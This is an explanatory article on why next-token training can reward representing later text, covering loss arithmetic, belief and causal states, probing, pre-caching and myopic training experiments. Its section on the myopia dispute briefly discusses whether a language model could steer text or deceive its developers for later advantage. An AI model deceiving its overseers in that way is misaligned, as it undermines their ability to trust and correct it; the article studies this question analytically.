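# How next-token prediction can reward representations of text further ahead

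## What a next-token predictor is trained to do

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, and for most of that training the next token is the only target. Yet researchers who examine the numbers inside trained models find information about words much further ahead, and sometimes about the situation the words describe. Why training produces this information, and how far the effect goes, bears on a larger dispute over whether prediction can give rise to a world model, an internal representation of a situation and how it changes. Object permanence is a narrow test case. A system has it if it continues to represent an object and its location while the object is out of sight.

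Television transcripts provide a simple example of text that can be predicted many words before it appears. In CNN's (2026) transcript of its afternoon programme of 16 July, a presenter says "Still to come" and begins a teaser about smoke from Canadian wildfires. Two more teasers follow, and the line "(COMMERCIAL BREAK)" appears about 120 words after "Still to come". The same half hour has two more breaks, one about 40 words after "Still ahead" and the other a little under 50 words after "coming up".

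Someone who reads "Still to come" can be fairly sure that a break will arrive within a couple of hundred words, but this hardly helps predict the very next word. After "smoke from Canadian", the word "wildfires" is likely because of "smoke" and "Canadian", and it would be about as likely in the middle of a long report with no break coming. The coming break matters slightly at a few places along the way, such as the "Plus" that opens another teaser, and a great deal where the last teaser ends and the transcriber's marker is due. The break is a piece of latent context, a fact about the situation that is not itself a token but shapes many later tokens. The puzzle, which this example illustrates but does not test, is that most of the predictive value of such a fact can lie far from the phrase that signaled it.

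### The loss and the training procedure

Training lowers a penalty, the next-token loss. At each position the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average over all T positions in a stretch of text:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The true next word is "all", so the penalty is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 using natural logarithms. If the next word had been "that", the penalty would have been about 2.53. The penalty is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of 1. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average penalty.

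Every position has the same weight in that average. Giving the break marker a low probability therefore adds as much to the loss as giving an equally low probability to the token straight after "Still to come", however far back the clue was. The name "next-token prediction" describes what the model outputs at each step and doesn't limit how much later a piece of information can become useful.

During this training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, not from its own earlier guesses, a practice known as teacher forcing. Whatever it predicted after "So long and thanks for", its next prediction starts from "So long and thanks for all". Raschka's *Next token prediction* explains that because the whole text is available in advance, a single pass can score every position at once, with a mask that keeps each position from seeing the tokens to its right. During generation,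 by contrast, the model outputs probabilities, a program selects one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Under teacher forcing, the model's output at one position cannot change the text that follows. The loss therefore rewards accurate prediction of what a writer wrote, not steering the passage towards an ending that is easy to predict. If the writer had an ending in mind, the model may need to guess that ending to predict the text well.

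Finished assistants also go through more than one kind of training. *Large Language Models* lists two stages after the first: tuning on instructions paired with good responses, which uses the same kind of loss, and then a stage that favours the responses people prefer, often through reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning scores whole responses that the model wrote, it can reward an early word for its effect on later ones. Evidence from a finished assistant therefore does not by itself show what the next-token loss produced.

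### Two ways of keeping the past

Nearly all large language models today are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a transformer as a row of columns, one for each token, with perhaps 12 to 96 layers in each column. Each column starts with a vector, or list of numbers, that represents its token, and every layer adds something to that vector. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. A final step turns the top hidden state in a column into probabilities for the next token.

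The columns exchange information only through attention. At each position, the model computes a "query" vector, a "key" vector and a "value" vector from the layer below. To update the state at one position, it compares that position's query with the keys from that position and each earlier one. It converts the match scores into weights that add up to one and takes a weighted sum of the values from those positions. A small network then processes the result within the column.

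Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and to the road if it continues "was too wide". A left-to-right model processes "it" before the adjective, so its state at "it" may have aspects of both candidates. That state doesn't change afterwards, but later positions can read it and combine it with the adjective.

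The same holds for the transcript. At the end of the last teaser, attention can reach back 120 words to the hidden states above "Still to come". Those states might contain little more than the words themselves, which would leave the later position to work out that a break is due. Or they might already contain the conclusion. Either arrangement could yield a good prediction of the marker, and the output alone does not tell them apart. (The topmost state in a column is a special case. It feeds the prediction at its own position and nothing else, so anything that later positions are to read has to be present lower down.)

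A recurrent network, the older design, reads one token at a time and cannot look back at its past states. It keeps a hidden state of fixed size, which it recomputes at each step from the new token and the previous state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out that this state must hold information for both the current prediction and future ones. In practice, it tends to hold mostly information about recent tokens. In their example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", the network has to retain the plural "flights" to predict "were", even though the nearer singular noun "airline" makes "was" more likely. Training adds to the problem because the signal from a distant error is multiplied once per step as it passes back, and often shrinks to almost nothing. Long short-term memory networks, a later kind of recurrent network, ease both problems with a separate memory and learned gates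 that control what to erase and what to add.

In a recurrent network, then, the information that a break is coming must survive about 120 updates to a single vector. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which proposes an addition to the usual training objective, argues that transformers "lack an inherent incentive" to compress history into a compact state because they can look up past tokens. The most complete such state is a belief state, a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the whole future. If a transformer's hidden state holds something like a belief state, that needs explaining, because the architecture did not force it to. A failure to find one is harder to interpret, because the model may compute the information later, when it is needed.

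Interest in what next-word predictors represent goes back to recurrent networks. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained one on 27,354 words of two- and three-word sentences and found that its hidden states separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although the input encoding contained no information about these classes. Another of his networks learned strings in which each consonant determined how many vowels followed it. It could predict when the next consonant was due, but not which consonant it would be. Despite these results, people still commonly object that language models consider only one word at a time because they produce one word at a time.

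In models trained on language, and on games such as Othello, researchers have found that the hidden state at a position contains a good deal more than what helps predict the immediate next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) presents and then argues against an objection to this idea. Training encourages a model to compute whatever helps with the immediate next token, so one could reasonably expect the hidden state to contain nothing else. Earlier researchers did find this on certain artificial tasks.

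### Three claims about later text

People who say that a language model "looks ahead" may mean that one can read later content from its hidden states, that it computed something to help predict later tokens, or that it chose its current word because of a later one. People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of the others.

To show that a language model's hidden states contain information about later text, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a given fact from those states. For the commercial break, one could run a language model over thousands of transcripts, label each hidden state by whether a break followed within 150 words, train a simple classifier on some of the transcripts and test it on the rest. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, note the known weakness that a probe can learn to do the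 task itself, in which case its score overstates what the larger model had worked out. That risk would be high here because the input contains the phrase "still to come", so a classifier that saw only the words would also do well. The probe's result means little until it is compared with a baseline like that. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in one artificial task by probing for a quantity that their probe could not have calculated from the input.

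Even a clean probing result doesn't show why the information is there. The phrase "for the sake of later tokens" describes an effect of training, not an intention. When the model gives the break marker too low a probability, the resulting correction also runs back through attention and adjusts the computation at "Still to come". If this leads the model to compute something there that doesn't help the current prediction, Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching. They call it breadcrumbs if the model was already computing it for the current prediction and later positions merely benefit.

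A finished hidden state might look the same under either training history, so the evidence has to come from training. Researchers can train a second model in which the loss at later positions cannot adjust what the model computes at earlier ones, then measure what that model does worse. Wu and colleagues call this way of training a model myopic training. Researchers can also follow a normal training run and estimate which part of the training signal built a particular feature, as Rofin and colleagues do. Rofin and colleagues count a feature as useless for predicting the next token only if some optimal predictor of that token does not compute the feature at all.

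The claim about choice is about cause and effect inside a running model, so testing it requires an intervention. A researcher changes a hidden state during a run and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an intervention on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan. They found that, given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, then ended the line with that word. When they subtracted the "rabbit" part of the internal state, the line ended in "habit". When they injected "green", it ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

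A changed ending is only part of the evidence the claim requires. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, and backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the preceding words so that they lead up to the later one. The paper requires evidence of both. A model that stored "rabbit", wrote the middle of the line without regard to it and then fitted it in at the end would show only forward planning.

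The smallest cases of backward planning involve a single word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives models the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a noun the model has not yet produced. In a comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers behind the rhyming experiment used the example "An astronomer" to argue that even plain next-token training rewards a very small plan, because a model has to work out the word after "An" to predict "An" well.

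That reward arises at the position just before "an". Representing "accountant" there helps the model predict "an", so it could learn to do this with no correction from any later position. It would then choose its present word because of a later one without computing anything purely for later use. In the commercial break example, the model might compute at "Still to come" that a break is near solely because this will help 120 words later, with no effect on its choice of the next word. A probe could succeed in either case, so its success would not distinguish between them.

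## What the lowest possible loss requires

A model benefits from representing a coming commercial break only if doing so lowers its loss at some position. We can use elementary probability to work out how much the loss can fall, and at which positions, without examining a trained network. This argument supports a strong conclusion about what a perfect predictor can predict, but a much weaker one about what any particular hidden state contains.

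### From single tokens to whole texts

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits (the unit of loss when the logarithm is to base 2). They add up to 6 bits, which is minus the logarithm of 1/64, the probability the model gives the whole text. Scoring a model one token at a time therefore amounts to scoring it on whole texts.

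Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write out what follows. Let P be the distribution that the training texts come from and p the model's distribution. On average over texts of T tokens,

T × L(p) = H(P) + KL(P‖p)

The first term on the right, the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over whole texts is from the true one. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the loss reaches its minimum only if the model gives the right probability to every possible text, and therefore to every continuation of every opening that can occur. One could estimate the chance of a commercial break within 150 words of "Still to come" by sampling many continuations of that phrase from such a model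 and counting how many contain a break within that span.

One can also compute the correct probability of the next token from the probabilities of whole texts, by adding up the probabilities of all texts that begin with the passage plus that token, then dividing by the total for all texts that begin with the passage. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) starts from the chain rule and establishes a one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and energy-based models, which assign a score to a whole sequence at once. The paper shows that this correspondence is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, a formula from reinforcement learning in which the value of a step includes the value of what can come after it.

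The argument so far ignores how much computation prediction takes. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can produce such texts easily by choosing the primes first, multiplying them, and putting the product at the front. A model that reads from left to right gets the product before the primes, so it has to factor the product to predict them, which computer scientists believe is infeasible once the numbers are large enough. No practical model reaches the lowest possible loss on text like this, even though the chain rule still holds.

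### Belief states and causal states

Running the model forward token by token produces the full distribution over possible continuations, but the hidden state at any one position need not contain that distribution. The concept of a belief state gives a way to ask whether it does. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a vector as a belief state for a passage if some procedure, given that vector alone, can sample the rest of the text with the correct probabilities. Such a vector contains all the information in the passage that helps predict what follows.

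In 1989 the physicists Crutchfield and Young proposed a closely related idea, which was to group the possible histories of a process by what they imply about its future. This was the starting point of a field called computational mechanics. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same distribution over all futures. A sequence of coin tosses has a single causal state because past tosses don't affect later ones, while a pattern that repeats every seven symbols has seven.

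*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes a way to find the causal states by sorting histories into groups. One first groups all histories that give the same distribution for the next symbol, then splits any group whose histories give different distributions over the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the groups that remain when looking further ahead produces no more splits.

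Hu and colleagues give about the smallest example in which grouping histories by their next letter loses information needed to predict the rest of the sequence. Suppose that only two sequences exist, ACA and BCB, and that they are equally likely. The next letter is certain to be C after either "A" or "B", so grouping by the next letter puts the two histories together. Grouping by the next two letters separates them, because "A" continues with "CA" and "B" with "CB". Predicting the C doesn't require remembering the first letter, but predicting the letter after it does.

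Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict futures of every length as well as the complete history does. They also prove that any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must be at least as fine, except for histories with zero probability. So a vector is a belief state only if it determines which causal state the history is in, though it may also contain any amount of extra detail.

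Shalizi (2016), in *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*, points out that Crutchfield and Young, as physicists, used the word "causal" more loosely than statisticians do. The states describe what tends to follow what, but not what would follow if someone intervened.

Causal states also leave out any feature of the world that doesn't affect later observations. Suppose that in transcripts of a magic show, the presenter reports putting a coin under either the left cup or the right cup. If nothing in the later text depends on which cup it was, the two reports lead to the same causal state, and even a perfect predictor doesn't need to remember the difference. If the presenter sometimes lifts a cup 200 words later, the reports lead to different causal states, and a perfect predictor must be able to tell them apart at that point. How strongly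 training rewards anything like object permanence therefore depends on how often hidden things affect later text in the training data.

### The commercial break in numbers

A simplified transcript lets us calculate how much a cue helps prediction. Suppose a cue such as "Still to come" appears in half of all transcripts. Each of the next four words comes from a list of 16 programme words, all equally likely, whether or not the cue appeared. From the fifth word on, transcripts with the cue switch to a separate list of 16 advertising words, again all equally likely, and the other transcripts keep using the programme words.

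A model that makes full use of the cue always has 16 equally likely words to choose from, so its loss is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, at every position. A model that is otherwise perfect but has lost the cue also has a loss of 4 bits at each of words 1 to 4. At word 5, either list could apply, so it has to spread its probability over 32 words and its loss rises to 5 bits. At word 6 the loss returns to 4 bits, because word 5 reveals whether the break has begun. Retaining the cue therefore reduces the loss by exactly 1 bit at word 5 and not at all at word 1.

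The histories with and without the cue give the same distribution over the next four words but different distributions over the next five, so they belong to different causal states.

Because every position counts equally in the loss, using the cue would still lower the total loss by 1 bit if the break came after 120 words instead of four. The reduction can't exceed 1 bit, because a yes-or-no fact with even odds contains only 1 bit of information. Averaged over 500 words, that is 0.002 bits per word, so a fact can matter a great deal at one position and still have very little effect on the average loss that training lowers.

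In real transcripts, a coming break also slightly affects the words leading up to it. To allow for this, suppose the cue restricts word 1 to eight of the 16 programme words and everything else stays as before.

| Position | Saving if the cue affects only word 5 onwards | Saving if the cue also restricts word 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Words 2 to 4 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Word 5 | 1 bit | 0.689 bits |
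| Word 6 onwards | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Total | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the restriction, the loss on word 1 for a model that has the cue is 3 bits when the cue appeared and 4 bits when it did not, an average of 3.5. A model without the cue has to use a blend, giving each of the eight favoured words a probability of 3/32 and each of the other eight 1/32, and its average loss is 3.811 bits. Having the cue therefore lowers the average loss on word 1 by 0.311 bits, which is an immediate reward.

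The reward at word 5 falls to 0.689 bits because a model that has lost the cue can now partly infer from word 1 whether the cue appeared. A word from the favoured eight raises the probability that it did from one in two to two in three, and any other word rules the cue out. The total reward is still 1 bit, but part of it now comes at word 1.

This division matters for the contrast between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In the simpler version, computing anything about the break doesn't help predict word 1, so if the model computes it at that position, the benefit must come from predicting word 5. In the version with the restriction, the 0.311 bits are enough for training to reward the computation, and the model may just reuse the result to predict word 5. Ordinary text is probably closer to the second version, since most facts about a situation affect the wording a little well before they affect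 it a lot.

### What the loss leaves open

Any model that can access the cue by word 5 gains the bit there. The loss doesn't depend on when the model interprets the cue, so a transformer that attends back to "Still to come" only when predicting word 5 can do as well as one that inferred immediately that a break was near.

Hu and colleagues prove this with the sequences ACA and BCB. Their encoder outputs the same vector after "A" as after "B", but different vectors after "AC" and "BC". An output layer can use these vectors to predict C in the second place and the right letter in the third. The total loss is 1 bit, all of it on the unpredictable first letter, and no predictor can do better. Yet the vector after the first letter is not a belief state, because it doesn't encode which letter that was. The proof concerns only the vector that enters the output layer. A transformer that behaved like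 this would still have the letter in its lower layers at that position, where attention could retrieve it later.

The definition of a belief state also sets no limit on how much computation the sampling procedure may use, so the plain text of the passage qualifies, and so do all of a transformer's stored hidden states taken together. For example, the number 49990139543 determines its own prime factors, so any passage that contains the number in that sense contains information about them, even if no one has worked them out. Evidence for a world model therefore has to show that the model has put information about the future into a form it can readily use, not just that the information is present somewhere.

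The conclusion is much stronger for a recurrent network, which has no stored text to go back to. In *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that a set of states predicts the entire future as well as possible if each state predicts the next symbol as well as the full history would, and each new state follows from the old state and the new symbol alone. Roughly, this works because one can use the state to predict the next symbol, update the state, and repeat as far ahead as one likes.

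A recurrent network computes each hidden state from the previous one and the latest token. If its state were the same after "A" and "B", it would also be the same after "AC" and "BC", and the network would get the third letter wrong half the time. Perfect next-token prediction therefore requires a recurrent network to hold a belief state at every step.

A transformer can predict the next token perfectly even if its next top hidden state cannot be predicted from its current one and the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a second training target that makes the next state predictable in this way. The paper proves that a transformer that meets both targets perfectly has belief states. Researchers have also found belief states in some transformers trained only to predict the next token, but the next-token loss alone does not explain them.

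Limited capacity may be part of the explanation. Each column of a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If getting from the cue to the right prediction takes more steps than one column can perform, earlier columns have to do some of the work, and a model that uses them this way will have a lower loss than one that leaves all the work to the column making the prediction.

Limited capacity can also work against early computation, because whatever a column computes for later positions takes up room that the current prediction could use. Suppose a hidden state can hold either the cue, which would reduce the loss at word 5 by 1 bit, or a detail that would reduce the loss at word 1 by 0.3 bits, but not both. The total loss is lowest if the model keeps the cue and predicts word 1 slightly less well. If the cue reduced the loss by only 0.2 bits, keeping the detail would be better. With unlimited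 space, the model could keep both. How real models make this tradeoff has to be measured, though Wu and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the training signal from the immediate prediction stayed larger than the signal from later ones throughout training.

Training may also fail to find the lowest loss. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task in which several paths lead out from a central node. The text lists the connections, names the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and then gives the path from centre to goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model must choose the correct path. Each later step has only one way onwards. Under teacher forcing, the model always sees the true previous node, so it soon learns to follow connections without regard to the goal. After that, only the loss on the first step rewards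 looking ahead.

Hu and colleagues prove that learning the first step is then at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones). Parity is known to be hard for the gradient-based methods that train neural networks. In their experiments, with eight million examples for each type of graph, ordinary next-token transformers did no better than picking a path at random.

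Choosing at random between two paths adds 1 bit to the loss at that step, and choosing among five adds about 2.3. The reward for looking ahead was therefore at least as large as in the commercial break example, and it came on the very next token. Hu and colleagues note that transformers can represent the solution. Training still did not find it, even though it would have lowered the loss, so a model's failure to look ahead is weak evidence that its objective did not reward doing so.

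### A guarantee that does not need a perfect model

No real language model reaches the lowest possible loss, and small errors at each token can add up over a long text. Cao and Vempala ask what we can conclude about a model that has only the lowest loss achievable at its size.

Their standard is whether a program of limited size can tell the model's text from real text. A distinguisher is a program that reads a passage and the k tokens that follow it, then outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 when the model wrote those k tokens than when they come from the original document, averaged over all positions. A model is ε-indistinguishable if no distinguisher up to a given size has an advantage greater than ε in either direction.

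In the simplified transcripts, a distinguisher could output 1 whenever word 5 comes from the wrong list. It would flag no real transcripts, but half of the continuations from a model that had lost the cue.

If the model's average loss is δ above the floor, measured in natural logarithms, no distinguisher looking at a window of k tokens can have an advantage greater than √(kδ/2). When δ is 0.001, this bound is about 0.07 for a window of 10 tokens, but about 0.7 for a window of 1,000 tokens, which guarantees very little. The bound is also hard to apply to natural language because nobody knows the exact floor.

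The main theorem avoids this difficulty by using a distinguisher to improve the model. If a distinguisher has an advantage of α over a model, one can alter the model to give less probability to the continuations that the distinguisher flags. Overlapping windows would interfere with one another, so Cao and Vempala divide the text into separate blocks of k tokens, choosing the starting point that helps most. Within each block, they multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−α) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. They prove that this lowers the average next-token loss by at least α²/4k.

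They then show that a recurrent network only modestly larger than the original can make the altered predictions. The extra nodes run the distinguisher and step through the possible continuations, using a second copy of the network's working memory as scratch space. So if a distinguisher with a real advantage exists, a somewhat larger network has a lower loss. This means that if the best network of the next size up improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher of the given size has an advantage above ε, even if nobody knows what the distinguishers look like or trains against them.

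For a window of 10 tokens and an ε of 0.1, the threshold is an improvement of 0.00025 per token. The loss starts no higher than the loss from uniform guessing and cannot go below zero, so only a limited number of sizes can be followed by an improvement that large. Cao and Vempala pick a starting size at random from a range of ten times that many sizes, so there is at least a 90% chance that the first two sizes they compare will be enough.

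The network this requires is fairly small. Its size grows at most in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size limit on the distinguishers, and does not depend on the document's length. But the bound on its running time, measured in internal steps, grows exponentially with k, because the construction goes through every possible continuation of k tokens. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text. Prime factors are again the example, since a small program can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, but finding one may take an enormous amount of computation.

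The theorem is the best available mathematical support for the idea that next-token training captures long-range structure, but its assumptions don't closely match actual language models. It covers recurrent networks, not transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size and running time, but the failures on the path-finding task show that this isn't guaranteed. It also leaves open how much training text this would need.

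The theorem is also about output, though for a recurrent network it lets us infer something about the internals too, because any information from the past that affects later output must pass through a fixed set of nodes. A similar guarantee for transformers would not support the same inference, since a transformer could produce equally convincing text by going back to the earlier text.

### Prediction, steering and the dispute over myopia

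In 2022 and 2023, people on online AI safety forums argued about whether language models are "myopic". Some hoped that a system concerned only with its next output would have no reason to deceive its developers for a later advantage. Much of the disagreement arose because people used the word for at least four different properties.

Both sides of the dispute over whether language models are myopic could be right, because they defined the word differently. Some took a myopic model to be one that works out nothing beyond the next token. They denied that language models are myopic, citing cases like "an accountant", where the model works out the noun in order to predict "an". Their opponents accepted such cases, but took a myopic model to be one that never increases its loss on the current token to reduce its loss on later ones. Working out the noun to predict "an" involves no such tradeoff.

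Others were thinking of how the hidden states are trained. By this standard, ordinary transformer training is not myopic, because corrections from later positions also shape those states. One participant went further and said that models will give up some accuracy on the next token to predict later tokens more accurately. When others asked whether this would happen even with unlimited capacity, participants replied that it would not. This agrees with the example of the hidden state with room for only one fact.

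The remaining sense is steering, which means choosing a token because of its effect on the text that follows. This sense matters most for worries about deception. A small calculation confirms that teacher forcing does not reward steering the text towards something easy to predict.

Suppose that at a certain point 10% of transcripts continue with a stock closing announcement, whose remaining words are perfectly predictable, and 90% continue with an interview, whose remaining words add 40 bits of loss. A model that gives the two branches their true probabilities has an average loss of 0.469 bits at the branching point and 36 bits afterwards. If the model raises the probability of the announcement to 50%, its average loss at the branching point rises to 1 bit. Its later loss stays at 36 bits because 90% of the training transcripts still contain the interview, so training on fixed text doesn't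 reward the model for steering toward the more predictable branch. If developers instead had the model write the text itself and scored it on how predictable the result was, the same change would reduce the later loss to 20 bits, which would reward steering.

The logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the model outputs the true probabilities. The best prediction for the next 100 tokens taken together is the true distribution over them, which already determines the true distribution over the first token, and that is the best prediction for the first token alone. A perfect predictor would therefore output the same next-token probabilities whether developers scored it on one token or on 100. Limited capacity can bring back a conflict between early and late accuracy, but even then the model gains nothing from favouring convenient continuations. In the example with room for only one fact,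 the model has less information for predicting word 1, but its average loss is still lowest when it outputs the true probabilities given what it has kept.

This reasoning covers only what training rewards, and a network could still acquire a habit that training never rewarded. A model can also produce text that steers because it is predicting a person who steers, such as a presenter leading a segment toward the break. The calculation also assumes that the training text is independent of the model's output. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses violates that assumption, as does, to some degree, training on web pages that contain text from earlier versions of the model.

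## How later tokens shape earlier computation, and what happens when that signal is cut

Inferring from "Still to come" that a commercial break is near hardly improves a transformer's prediction of the next word, but training can still produce that computation in two ways. Gradients from the loss at a later position can flow back through attention and change how the model computes the earlier state. Or the model can learn the computation at a position where it helps predict the next word and then repeat it elsewhere, because every position uses the same weights. Researchers have tested both mechanisms by blocking them during training and comparing the resulting models.

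### How a later error reaches an earlier state

The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It computes the gradient by backpropagation, working backwards from the loss through every calculation that contributed to it.

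Suppose a model gives the marker "(COMMERCIAL BREAK)" too low a probability after the last teaser, 120 words after "Still to come". Backpropagation first calculates how the hidden state at the teaser's last word would have to change to make the marker more likely. Part of that state is attention's weighted sum of earlier value vectors, so backpropagation next calculates how those values would have to change, and how the keys would have to change to direct more attention to the useful positions. The model computed the key and value at "Still to come" by multiplying the hidden state there by two weight matrices. Backpropagation therefore calculates how those matrices and that hidden state would have to change, and then how the lower-layer weights that produced the state would have to change.

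The size of the correction depends on how much attention weight the later position gave the earlier one. If "Still to come" received 1% of the attention weight, its value vector gets 1% of the correction to the weighted sum. Attention can link the two positions in a single step, so distance doesn't directly weaken the signal the way it does in a recurrent network.

Wu and colleagues write this out by imagining that each position has its own copy of the weights. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ is the copy of the weights at position i, the gradient of the summed loss is

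∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all pairs with j ≥ i

When j equals i, the term trains position i to predict its own next token. When j is greater than i, the term adjusts the computation at i to improve a later prediction, and this signal can produce pre-caching. There are no terms with j less than i, because earlier positions can't see later ones. A passage with 64 predictions has 64 terms from positions' own losses and 2,016 from later losses. The terms from later losses need not be stronger in total, though, and in Pythia-410M they were weaker.

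### What shared weights add

Rofin and colleagues show that because a real transformer has only one copy of its weights, there is another way for training to produce features that don't help predict the next token. They choose one hidden state, at a given position and layer, and split the gradient into three parts by route. The direct part runs through that state from the prediction at the same position, the pre-cached part runs through it from predictions at later positions, and the shared part doesn't run through it.

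Running backpropagation twice separates the parts. The first run is normal, and the second holds the chosen state constant so that no gradient passes through it. The gradient that remains in the second run is the shared part. The difference between the runs is the direct part when taken for the loss at the same position, and the pre-cached part when taken for the losses at later positions. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

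In the commercial break example, the shared part can create a feature that is useless where it appears. Suppose training builds a circuit, a set of weights that work together, which responds to the wording of teasers and signals that a break is near. At the end of the last teaser, the circuit makes the marker more likely, and the loss at that position alone is enough to reward it. But the same weights also process the words just after "Still to come". If the wording that triggers the circuit is already visible there, the circuit will respond about 100 words before its output is useful. It can respond this early without any correction passing from the marker back to the earlier state.

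Some apparent evidence of looking ahead is ambiguous because a model uses the same weights for all text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cites research in which language models retrieved facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as its name appeared. The post interprets this as work done for later tokens, because the next word is almost certainly "is". But in some sentences the location helps predict the next word or two, as in "the Eiffel Tower in Paris". A circuit that learned to retrieve the location for those sentences could also run in sentences where the next word is "is".

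### Removing the later signal

Wu and colleagues measure what the later signal contributes by removing it. In their version of myopic training, the model still uses the hidden states at earlier positions, but backpropagation treats those states as constants. An error at the break marker can change how the later position uses the state at "Still to come", but not how the model computes that state.

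The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss an unrestricted model of the same design can reach. A large gap is evidence for pre-caching, whereas a gap near zero is evidence for breadcrumbs, because features computed for the current prediction then serve later positions almost as well as features computed specially for them.

A model can do a lot of pre-caching even when the gap is small. Suppose preparing for later tokens raises a model's loss on its current predictions by 0.5 and lowers its loss on later ones by 0.6. The gap would be only 0.1, even though the model devotes much of its capacity to later tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the local myopia bonus, for a particular trained model. They keep that model's past hidden states fixed and ask how much better a network could predict the current token if it read those states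 but didn't have to prepare anything for later positions. A large bonus would mean that the trained model gives up a lot of accuracy on the current token.

They also prove that training without the later signal leads to a myopic model, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. Myopic training also still uses the same weights at every position, so a myopic model can represent a coming break at "Still to come" if the same circuit helps predict the next token elsewhere. A small gap between myopic and ordinary training therefore doesn't show that everything in a hidden state helps predict the next token at that position.

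Wu and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial task that strongly favours early computation. At each step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a marker zₙ that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

The model has to copy the current number when the marker is 0 and add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is 1. A two-layer transformer can do this if its first layer computes sin(10xₙ) as each number arrives and its second layer adds up ten of these sines. The sine computed at each step doesn't help with the current output. Without it, though, the second layer would have to compute all ten sines and add them up, which is much harder to fit into one layer.

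The table gives the loss of two-layer models after training on 30 million sequences, divided by p so that the columns are comparable.

| Type of training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26 when every target is a sum, so the myopic model learned nothing useful in that case. The normally trained model learned to compute the sines even when sums were rarest, with p at 0.01, although there was then a 90% chance that none of the next ten outputs would need a given sine.

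Linear probes confirmed how the normal model did it. After the first layer, a probe could read the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier ones. After the second layer, it could read those too. The probe could not have calculated the sine from the number, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation.

*Distillation of 'Do language models plan for future tokens'* (2024), a summary of the paper, reports that the myopic model's loss on the artificial task stayed at its starting level for the entire run, while the normal model's loss was flat at zero for most of it. The researchers thought more training was unlikely to help the myopic model, though they couldn't rule it out.

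Wu and colleagues found a similar result with multiplication. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on ten million multiplication problems, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. When multiplying four-digit numbers by eight-digit numbers, the normal model scored 99% and the myopic model 26%.

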